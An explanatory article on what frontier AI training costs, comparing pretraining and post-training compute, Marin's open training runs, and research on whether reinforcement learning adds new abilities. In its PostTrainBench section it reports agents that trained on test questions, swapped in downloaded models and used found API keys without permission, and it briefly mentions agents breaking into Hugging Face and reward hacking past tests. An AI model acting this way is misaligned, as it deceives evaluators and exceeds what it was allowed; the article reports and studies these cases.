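On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI, which had published its own losses in November. At about the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took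 considerably less.

This limit apparently includes post-training as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. The word "most" allows exceptions, though. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of frontier models, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the limit, and probably Opus 5.5 as well.

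Turning 10²⁶ FLOP into dollars takes three assumptions:

- The chips work as fast as DeepSeek's did in V3's pretraining, which was about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour.
- A GPU-hour costs $2.
- Generating text gets a fifth as much done per GPU-hour as pretraining does. Averaged over generation and training, each reinforcement learning FLOP then takes twice as many GPU-hours as a pretraining FLOP.

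| Reinforcement learning's share of the 10²⁶ FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 million | $161 million |
| Half | 121 million | $242 million |
| 90% | 153 million | $306 million |

A model at the limit would therefore cost between $160 million and $310 million, or less on newer chips that do more work per dollar. At the on-demand cloud prices of June 2026, it would cost about five times as much. The top row amounts to 25,000 chips running for four and a half months, or the 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3 running for about nine years.

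That is a lot of money, but 10²⁶ FLOP is only about ten times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model. backslashN worried that proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters might miss projects of this size. Nesov answered that that depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model as strong as Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest training methods.

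Nesov's guesses give a rough estimate of post-training's share for Claude Opus 4.x. He now thinks the model may have about 450 billion active parameters and about 60 pretraining tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining would take 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If total training compute stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, post-training used at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 37% of pretraining in FLOP and about 74% in GPU-hours. That much compute could generate and train on 7.5 trillion tokens, more than 35 times the most that R1-Zero could have generated.

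These are guesses about a model whose size Anthropic has never published. If the model had half as many parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter, pretraining would take a quarter of the compute, and post-training could be more than four times as large. If the base model is about as big as Nesov supposes, the limit makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that post-training used more compute than pretraining.

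The limit may also leave out compute that went into the model indirectly. DeepSeek's official figure for V3 did not include the reasoning model used as its teacher, and Anthropic might leave out teacher models too. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a complete count would include some of Mythos's training compute.

### Fitting the two figures together

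A company can spend most of its compute on post-training and still release models that each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 55% of that went to post-training, as SemiAnalysis projects for the two companies together, Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion on post-training that quarter. This would pay for 18 models at the highest cost in the table above, including their pretraining.

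Anthropic released far fewer than 18 large models in those three months. A few models over the limit would account for some of the difference, as would the unreleased internal models from August and September in Kaplan's charts. SemiAnalysis's percentage might also be too high for Anthropic, since it combines two companies that may divide their compute differently. But the gap is so wide that most of the post-training money probably went to work other than the final runs of released models.

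Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid improvement in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need enormous amounts of it.

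Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its compute by stage. It came fairly close in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes public measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research that AI carried out.

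Those figures separate safety research from other research, so they don't show how the other 94% divides between pretraining and post-training. Even a split by stage would mean little for a single week, because it would depend on whether a big pretraining run was under way.

Nesov expects the next such run, for Anthropic's delayed model, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, 15 times the limit that McCandlish described. Under the same assumptions as before, that would cost $2.4 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. If he is right, pretraining's share at Anthropic will rise sharply in 2027, at least for a while.

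### Why reinforcement learning takes so much compute

Rollouts take far longer on some tasks than on others. The full Microsoft chart in Lambert's slides shows this for eight types of task, though Lambert notes that Microsoft is not at the frontier. A turn is one step in which the model writes something, usually before getting a result from a tool. The last column multiplies the median by eight, a common number of attempts per problem in GRPO.

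| Type of task | Median duration | Median turns | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 | 16 minutes |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 | 16 minutes |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 56 minutes |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 | 1.6 hours |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 | 4.5 hours |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 6.8 hours |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 7.7 hours |
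| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 12.4 hours |

A software engineering attempt runs about 46 times as long as an instruction-following one, but it also yields only one score if only the final result is checked. The hours in the last column are not GPU-hours, because a group of chips works on many attempts at once, but every unfinished attempt takes up memory and needs a working sandbox. A million attempts a day, averaging an hour each, would mean about 42,000 in progress at any moment.

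Lambert's guess of millions of tokens for each of the longer tasks looks high if the model writes them all. Writing a million tokens in 93 minutes would require about 180 tokens a second even without pauses for tools, which is fast for a large model. His guess is easier to believe if it includes files, web pages and error messages the model reads. Reading a token costs less than writing one, so the million-token rollouts in the earlier worked example would cost less if much of each one were text from tools.

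Long attempts also make each chip less productive. The system keeps a KV cache, which stores numbers for every earlier token so that they don't have to be recomputed at each step. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes a number, needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then takes 2.5 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens takes 246 gigabytes, more than the memory of three H100s. Fewer long attempts fit in memory at once, so the chips produce fewer tokens each time they read the model's parameters. This is why DeepSeek and MiniMax put so much work into more efficient forms of attention.

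Grading adds to the cost when no program can check the answer. Lambert notes that current environments rely heavily on language models to grade such tasks. Monitoring adds a further cost, because another model reads what an agent writes and does, including its reasoning, to catch misbehaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI put this overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A month earlier, its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

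Under the earlier assumptions, every 100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning include about 62 for generating attempts and 38 for training. A grader as large as the model adds about 12 GPU-hours if it reads each attempt once, as efficiently as the training part runs. Monitoring all the generated attempts at OpenAI's rate adds about 12 more. Together, grading and monitoring increase the total GPU-hours by about a quarter, and a grader that writes out long reasoning before giving a score would increase them further.

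Nearly all of the monitoring compute goes to checking harmless actions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's system checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures cover agents' work at Anthropic generally, so they don't show how much monitoring its reinforcement learning runs need.

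The tasks also cost money, which a compute share doesn't include. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's staff, reports that a single high-quality software engineering task now costs more than $10,000. DeepSeek's official figure for all of V3's post-training was $10,000. The summary also reports that the laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year.

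A developer can use a task many times, so a $10,000 task used for a thousand attempts costs $10 per attempt. In the earlier worked example, a million-token attempt by a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about $1 of compute, so the task would cost about ten times as much as the compute. For a model with 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's guess for Opus 4.x, the compute costs about $12 per attempt, nearly the same as the task.

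## What do the costs of single training runs leave out?

The price of a final training run leaves out most of what a company spends on research compute. At OpenAI in 2024, the runs that produced released models accounted for about a tenth of that spending. The price also leaves out people and their skills. A pretraining team has to get one very large run right, while post-training involves working through many smaller runs.

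### Final runs as a share of research compute

MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, compares those amounts with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. It also compares the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

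| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on experiments, synthetic data and other research as on final runs. The published costs of individual stages are an even smaller share of companies' research compute budgets. For example, the $534,700 MiniMax spent on M1's reinforcement learning was less than 0.4% of its spending on research compute for the year.

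Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars. They counted a base model only once if several releases shared it. Companies pay for a model's compute months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later.

They assumed $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the estimate could vary. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% and the appendix 1–10%. The middle of the lower range is about a third of the middle of the higher one, so using the lower range would make each reinforcement learning run about three times as expensive. The difference probably matters little for models from 2025, when reinforcement learning was still a small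 part of most runs, but it would matter a lot for later ones.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because the research budget still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending includes fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware it owns.

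The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to waste more GPU time than final runs do. If OpenAI's other research performed half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would still account for only about 17% of its operations, compared with 9.6% of its spending.

Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can read papers, study released models or train on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, using more than 13 million exchanges. With fewer experiments to run, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction if its video models are counted, but it is unclear whether Z.ai does. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

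The share is a weak test of the idea because a follower might cut spending on experiments and final runs by the same proportion, which would leave the share unchanged. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI. To repeat OpenAI's 2024 runs, a newcomer would have needed at least about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget, even if it could have skipped every experiment and still got everything right.

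### One run and $10 billion a quarter

A single training run at McCandlish's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $160 million to $310 million, or 1.6–3.1% of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which would buy one or two such runs at today's prices. OpenAI operates on a similar scale. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure.

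So a company that can afford one frontier run is still far from being able to operate as Anthropic does. A competitor may not need the full $10 billion a quarter, though, because that figure includes the cost of running Claude for customers, and a newcomer has none. If SemiAnalysis's projection for Anthropic and OpenAI together holds for Anthropic alone, about $6.2 billion went to pretraining, post-training and the experiments behind them. Two to four models at the limit would account for about a tenth of the $6.2 billion, similar to OpenAI's share in 2024.

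The comparison is also uncertain because part of each quarter's compute spending goes to models that will be released later. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, or 40% a quarter, so matching runs to the wrong quarter could shift the share by 40%. The total also doesn't separate research on pretraining from other research, a split that would matter to a newcomer who already has a strong base model.

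### The skills pretraining needs

A team usually gets one attempt at its largest pretraining run, and mistakes can surface after weeks of training. The best public account of such mistakes is a retrospective from Marin, a project that trains models in the open and now belongs to the American non-profit Open Athena. The retrospective covers a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.4 trillion tokens.

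The run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error, from early on. The model recovered from them at first. The team limited the size of parameter updates and then skipped suspicious updates altogether, but by step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unmanageable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer failed.

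The team eventually changed the architecture mid-run by adding QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers that attention compares from growing too large. They carried over the existing weights, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. Other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm helps, but Marin had left it out because an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had been stable without it.

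In the last phase, a cached dataset contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in an unusual format. This made the model do worse on the standard version of the test, where it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The shuffling method was also poor, so the model saw related documents in long stretches. Marin threw away 1.07 trillion tokens of training and repeated the phase with cleaner data and better shuffling. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

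At the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, the discarded phase would take about 152,000 H100 hours. At $2 an hour, that is $304,000, slightly more than all of R1's post-training cost. If the checkpoint at step 80,000 had been unusable, Marin would have lost about $760,000 of training at the same rates. For a $160 million run, repeating the same fraction of training as the discarded phase would cost about $27 million.

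Pretraining also takes skill in running clusters. Marin began the 32B run on four groups of Google's TPU chips that Google could take back at any time, dropped to three when spare capacity ran short, and later moved to a reserved group. With three groups, it had to make the amount of data per step divisible by three. Google's *Stanford's Marin foundation model* explains that Marin's software can add and remove groups of chips during training and continue if one disappears. A team without such software would have to write it or rent reserved chips.

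Data preparation has become a research project of its own. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes how Marin did it for a later model:

1. Collect 152 open datasets with 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens.
2. Remove 2.1 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 14 billion that overlap with benchmark answers.
3. Sort the remaining documents by topic and quality into 200 groups.
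4. Train just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and use their scores to predict which mixture will suit the large model.

A newcomer can copy much of this. Marin has published its code and the results of the small runs, and a few other labs had already released most of the raw tokens.

The later model suggests that pretraining has become more predictable, at least below the frontier. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a planned run of 18 trillion tokens. A couple of weeks into the run, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) described it as going "almost boringly well". Marin had ten full-time staff by then. An earlier model with 129 billion parameters had finished within 1% of the loss the team had predicted.

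The 535B run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around $4 million at V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation donated the compute, and the team expected pretraining to finish on 1 December. Ten people can evidently manage a run of this size, but this one uses only a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is weaker evidence about running a frontier cluster.

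Experience and money may not be enough to make pretraining succeed at the frontier. While OpenAI was having the pretraining problems that SemiAnalysis describes, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google improved their models by scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's shift toward post-training to better returns, which those problems may help explain.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered SemiAnalysis's claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This is consistent with a return to large-scale pretraining but doesn't explain what went wrong before.

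A company can also bring in partners. Arcee, an American start-up, made its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large with Prime Intellect, which provides training infrastructure, and DatologyAI, which prepares training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) lists staff from all three among its authors.

### The skills post-training needs

Reinforcement learning requires somebody to decide what counts as a good result for every kind of task, whereas in pretraining the next token in the text is always the right answer. For a bug fix, a developer can use the software's own tests. In one automated method that SemiAnalysis describes, a task is valid only if at least one test fails before the known fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and no other test breaks. A model can still earn the reward with code that passes those tests but fails on other inputs.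 Medical or financial work is harder to score, so laboratories hire doctors and finance professionals to write tasks, model solutions and grading rubrics.

Reinforcement learning software is also harder to keep stable, because it often generates attempts and updates the model at the same time. Some attempts start before an update and finish after it. The program that generates text and the one that trains on it may also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. These small errors can build up until training collapses, and their effects are often hard to distinguish from those of a badly chosen reward.

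Running a model's many attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning takes substantial engineering work. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot's systems can run more than 10,000 task instances at once. Harder tasks need more attempts before one succeeds, but running more attempts together slows each one down. Choices made in pretraining can partly solve this problem, because the base model's architecture determines how quickly it generates text. Someone who downloads a base model is stuck with its architecture, and if the model generates text slowly, every later reinforcement learning run costs more.

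Evaluation matters more here because developers have to choose between many candidate models. A useful test needs tasks that reflect expert knowledge, reliable scoring, and checks that the results support the claims people make from them, according to *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026). Even good benchmarks may not show which model to choose. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores barely differed. According to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, people found the differences by using the models on long tasks. A small team has far fewer users from whom it can learn about such differences.

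The cost of a single training run also leaves out the cost of obtaining post-training tasks. Pretraining could draw on a huge public stock of text, from Wikipedia to the web archive Common Crawl, but Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that no such stock of tasks exists. Developers can build some tasks automatically. The method described above started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of less than 5%. Developers buy other tasks. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and a working copy of a website for agents to practise on often cost about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies, and at that price two hundred would cost $4 million.

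### Marin Snowball

Snowball, which Marin released in October 2026, is a rare case of one small non-profit team doing both pretraining and post-training in public. It has 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth as much as Marin's 32B model. At V3's efficiency that would cost under $200,000, though training a model with so few active parameters probably uses chips less efficiently.

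Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, calls the pretraining run the project's most successful so far, and the base model beat the 32B model on the tests Marin had used to launch the 32B. But he compares post-training to a "hedge maze". The team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and only 14 belong to the released model's family tree. Within that tree, the team combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a form of preference training and model merging. Most of the 14 did worse than before on at least some benchmarks, even though the overall trend was upward.

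Feuer names two obstacles in reinforcement learning that more compute alone would not have removed. The open-source software is immature compared with what the leading companies use, and there is very little good public data. Other new labs buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams to write their own software. Marin built its system from open-source parts and had help from outside researchers, including one at Berkeley who worked on the reinforcement learning infrastructure.

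Marin estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The gap to the frontier as a whole is larger. Marin puts Snowball at the level of GPT-OSS, the open-weight family that OpenAI released in August 2025. Across all the benchmarks in Marin's comparison, Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better. A difference in average rank must exceed 4.14 to be statistically significant, so these results show only that the two models are close.

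Marin had worked on pretraining since 2024, but Snowball was its first model to get serious post-training, so Snowball doesn't prove that post-training is the harder stage. A team with the opposite history might well have found pretraining harder. Compute may also explain part of the lag. When Marin adjusted the comparison for training FLOP, Snowball had the best average rank, although its lead over the runner-up was not significant and Feuer calls the adjustment method immature. A team that downloaded a better base model would still face the obstacles he describes.

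### Are the skills becoming cheaper?

AI agents can now do some of this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single benchmark. The agents got no starter code or training data. The study used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing and health. Each attempt cost up to about $30 in rented GPU time, plus the cost of running the agent.

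In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding ability of Google's Gemma 3 4B. It found a dataset on the web, wrote a filter to keep test questions out, and started training on 203,000 examples, but the run timed out. It then cut the number to 20,000, and Gemma scored 28.7%. There was time for one more run, on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own computing cost $4.62.

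Agents' scores have risen quickly. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. In March 2026, the best agent reached 23.2%, which closed 36% of that gap. This was not far above the 18.1% that the base models got when the prompt included a few worked examples. By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers in China, then reported 39.0% for a team of agents built on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which closes 72% of the gap. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may already do better.

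How the researchers organised the agents made a large difference. A single GLM-5.2 agent scored 31.7%. Agents working alone tend to settle on supervised fine-tuning and then adjust the details, often changing several things at once. *TrainExplorer* gave its agents a library of more than 300 papers to choose methods from and let them change only one component at a time, so they could tell what had helped. Much of a post-training researcher's skill consists of habits like these, and it seems possible to write some of them down.

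The benchmark's task is easier than a developer's, though. An agent trains a separate model for each test, while a developer needs one model that does everything. This helps explain why the agents beat the official models at calling software functions, 92% to 85%, but lost to them on competition mathematics, 11% to 29%. The models are also tiny, a single chip is enough, and someone else has already built the evaluation. Doing well on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent can keep a reinforcement learning run stable on hundreds of chips.

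Someone also has to monitor the agents. In the March experiments, some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used API keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another model to check for banned training data and swapped models, and gave the agents it caught the base model's score. A company that delegated post-training to agents would need similar checks, and designing them takes the same skill as designing rewards.

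Rented training services make a different part of the work cheaper. With Tinker, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, customers write the training procedure and supply the data, and the company runs the training on its own cluster. Tinker trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so many customers can share the same chips. Customers don't need to manage a cluster or write distributed training software, which were among the harder things for Marin to build. But they can train only the models on offer, and they still have to find good tasks, decide how to score them and work out whether the result is better. Companies that already have the tasks are likely to gain most from such a service. SemiAnalysis gives the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf as examples of firms that could post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's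 resources, because they had good data from their own users.

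## How much ability comes from the base model and how much from post-training?

Both stages add a great deal of ability, and the balance between them has changed over time. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI made large gains through post-training, while its base models had hardly become better at predicting text. In 2026, its base models began to improve much faster. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those the base model already has.

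The disagreement matters to anyone who starts from downloaded weights. If post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has, a developer who downloads a strong base model has the part that is hardest to get, whereas if post-training creates abilities, much of the work remains. Even in the first case, post-training can be expensive, because bringing out a hidden ability can take a lot of compute and skill.

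### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, is the strongest early statement of the first view. It proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

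That was a striking result for 1,000 examples, but the judges were mostly rating single answers to the kind of question people ask a chatbot. Good style matters a lot in those ratings, and much less when a program checks the answer to a hard mathematics problem.

Later work on fine-tuning fits the hypothesis less well. If examples taught only a format, scores should stop rising once the model has learned it. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which scores kept rising along a power law up to 10,000 examples. Qi, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on between 50,000 and 400,000 mathematics examples, and its mathematics scores rose throughout that range. Its scores on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes fell, so the extra examples seem to have taught mathematics rather than reasoning in general.

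### Many attempts per problem

Reasoning models revived the question in 2025, because reinforcement learning had raised scores on mathematics and coding far more than a change of style could explain. To find out whether the base could already solve the same problems, researchers gave it many attempts at each one. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

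pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier one on 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
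| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores nearly three times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model is well ahead when each gets 32. In this example, training made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve and stopped it from solving another that the base model solved only rarely.

GRPO, the common reinforcement learning method described earlier, can easily have this effect. In 85% of groups of eight attempts at the harder problem, every attempt fails, and those groups contribute nothing to training. Most updates therefore come from the easier problem, and they can make the unusual approaches that sometimes solved the harder one even less likely.

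In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, testing both on mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained versions wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions easier to find without adding new ones. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a student model to solve problems that its own base model could not.

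Lucky guesses are a problem when a model gets this many attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Coding tests, where a guess almost never passes, showed the same pattern. Guessing may have inflated the base models' scores at the highest numbers of attempts, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

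*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning and reached a similar conclusion. GRPO amplified what the model could already do, while fine-tuning tended to replace old skills with new ones. Fine-tuning also changed the parameters more and made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions outside its training subject. The paper then tested whether freezing parts of the model would prevent this damage. Scores rose on a test of graduate-level science but fell on other tests, so the idea that the parameter changes caused the damage remains tentative.

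Amplification alone can produce large gains. Suppose a base model works through a problem step by step in 1% of its answers and gets 90% of those right. In the other 99%, it guesses immediately and is right 10% of the time, so its overall score is about 11%. If reinforcement learning makes it work step by step every time, its score rises to 90%, even though it has learned no new method. A large gain in ordinary scores therefore isn't enough to show that training created a new ability.

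### Can reinforcement learning add something new?

One reply is that early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. To keep the run from stalling, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On tasks it already did well on, pass@k sometimes fell, as in Yue's study.

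*ProRL* is good evidence that a long training run on varied tasks can take a model beyond its starting point. However, the run started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, rather than a plain base model, so the model had already learned to reason at length from a much larger teacher. Also, when a model fails a task a few hundred times, the task may be impossible for it, or the model may solve it once in 100,000 attempts. The difference hardly matters to an outsider, since nobody would pay for 100,000 attempts to get one answer.

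Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, think the result depends on how the developer does the reinforcement learning. They accept that some training only sharpens a model, concentrating probability on answers it already favours. Even rewards that don't depend on the right answer can do this, such as rewards for agreement among the model's own attempts. But sharpened models often do worse on hard competitions, where a solver has to try several strategies. Setlur and Kumar report that self-training on a varied set of problems soon becomes unstable and does much worse than training with correct scores. The scores therefore carry information that the base model can't supply.

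By their account, discovery happens when reinforcement learning teaches a model to chain basic skills within one attempt, such as trying a step, checking it, and going back if it was wrong. If each try at a problem succeeds 30% of the time and the model checks its work reliably, ten tries within one long attempt solve it 97% of the time. That is the base model's pass@10, but the user gets it from a single answer and doesn't need an answer key to choose among ten. One could call this elicitation, because the base model already had every skill in the chain, or creation, because it didn't put them together.

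The distinction becomes even less useful on long tasks. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row will complete 0.6% of tasks if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and 61% if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time. On a 1,000-step task, the less reliable agent would need more than 10²² attempts on average to succeed once. Reinforcement learning that only made each step more reliable would therefore give that agent an ability it lacked in practice. The studies above mostly used problems that take one answer, so they are weak evidence that a free base model already contains the abilities of a modern coding agent.

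### Same loss, different scores

Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 show how much post-training has contributed in much larger models. Kaplan explains that the pretraining loss in these figures doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it roughly measures the base model alone. He compared it with each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

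Each company measures loss on its own data, so only differences within a company mean anything. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, and 机器之心 give these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
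| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base, and the nearly identical losses fit that account. With the base held almost constant, the score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5, which had a better base but no large-scale reasoning training, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. In this comparison, post-training on the old base added about twice as many points as a new base did.

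The gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is more significant than it looks because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. It is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to about 42% for GPT-4.5. At OpenAI's rate of improvement before 2026, that gain would have taken 15 months.

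Scores rose by 10.5 points across the three Sonnets, with no change in loss to three decimal places. A later pair of Claude models shows the same reversal as o3 and GPT-4.5. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5, released in September, had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 was almost the same as the August model's, but it scored 179.4. The August model may just have had less post-training than the others.

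*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's interpretation that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A developer with GPT-4o's base model could expect to build a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and, with enough reinforcement learning, one as capable as o3. Kaplan uses this to argue against limits on AI development that rely on loss alone, and he has an interest in the result because his company is proposing a different measure. But the loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, which favours the measure he criticises.

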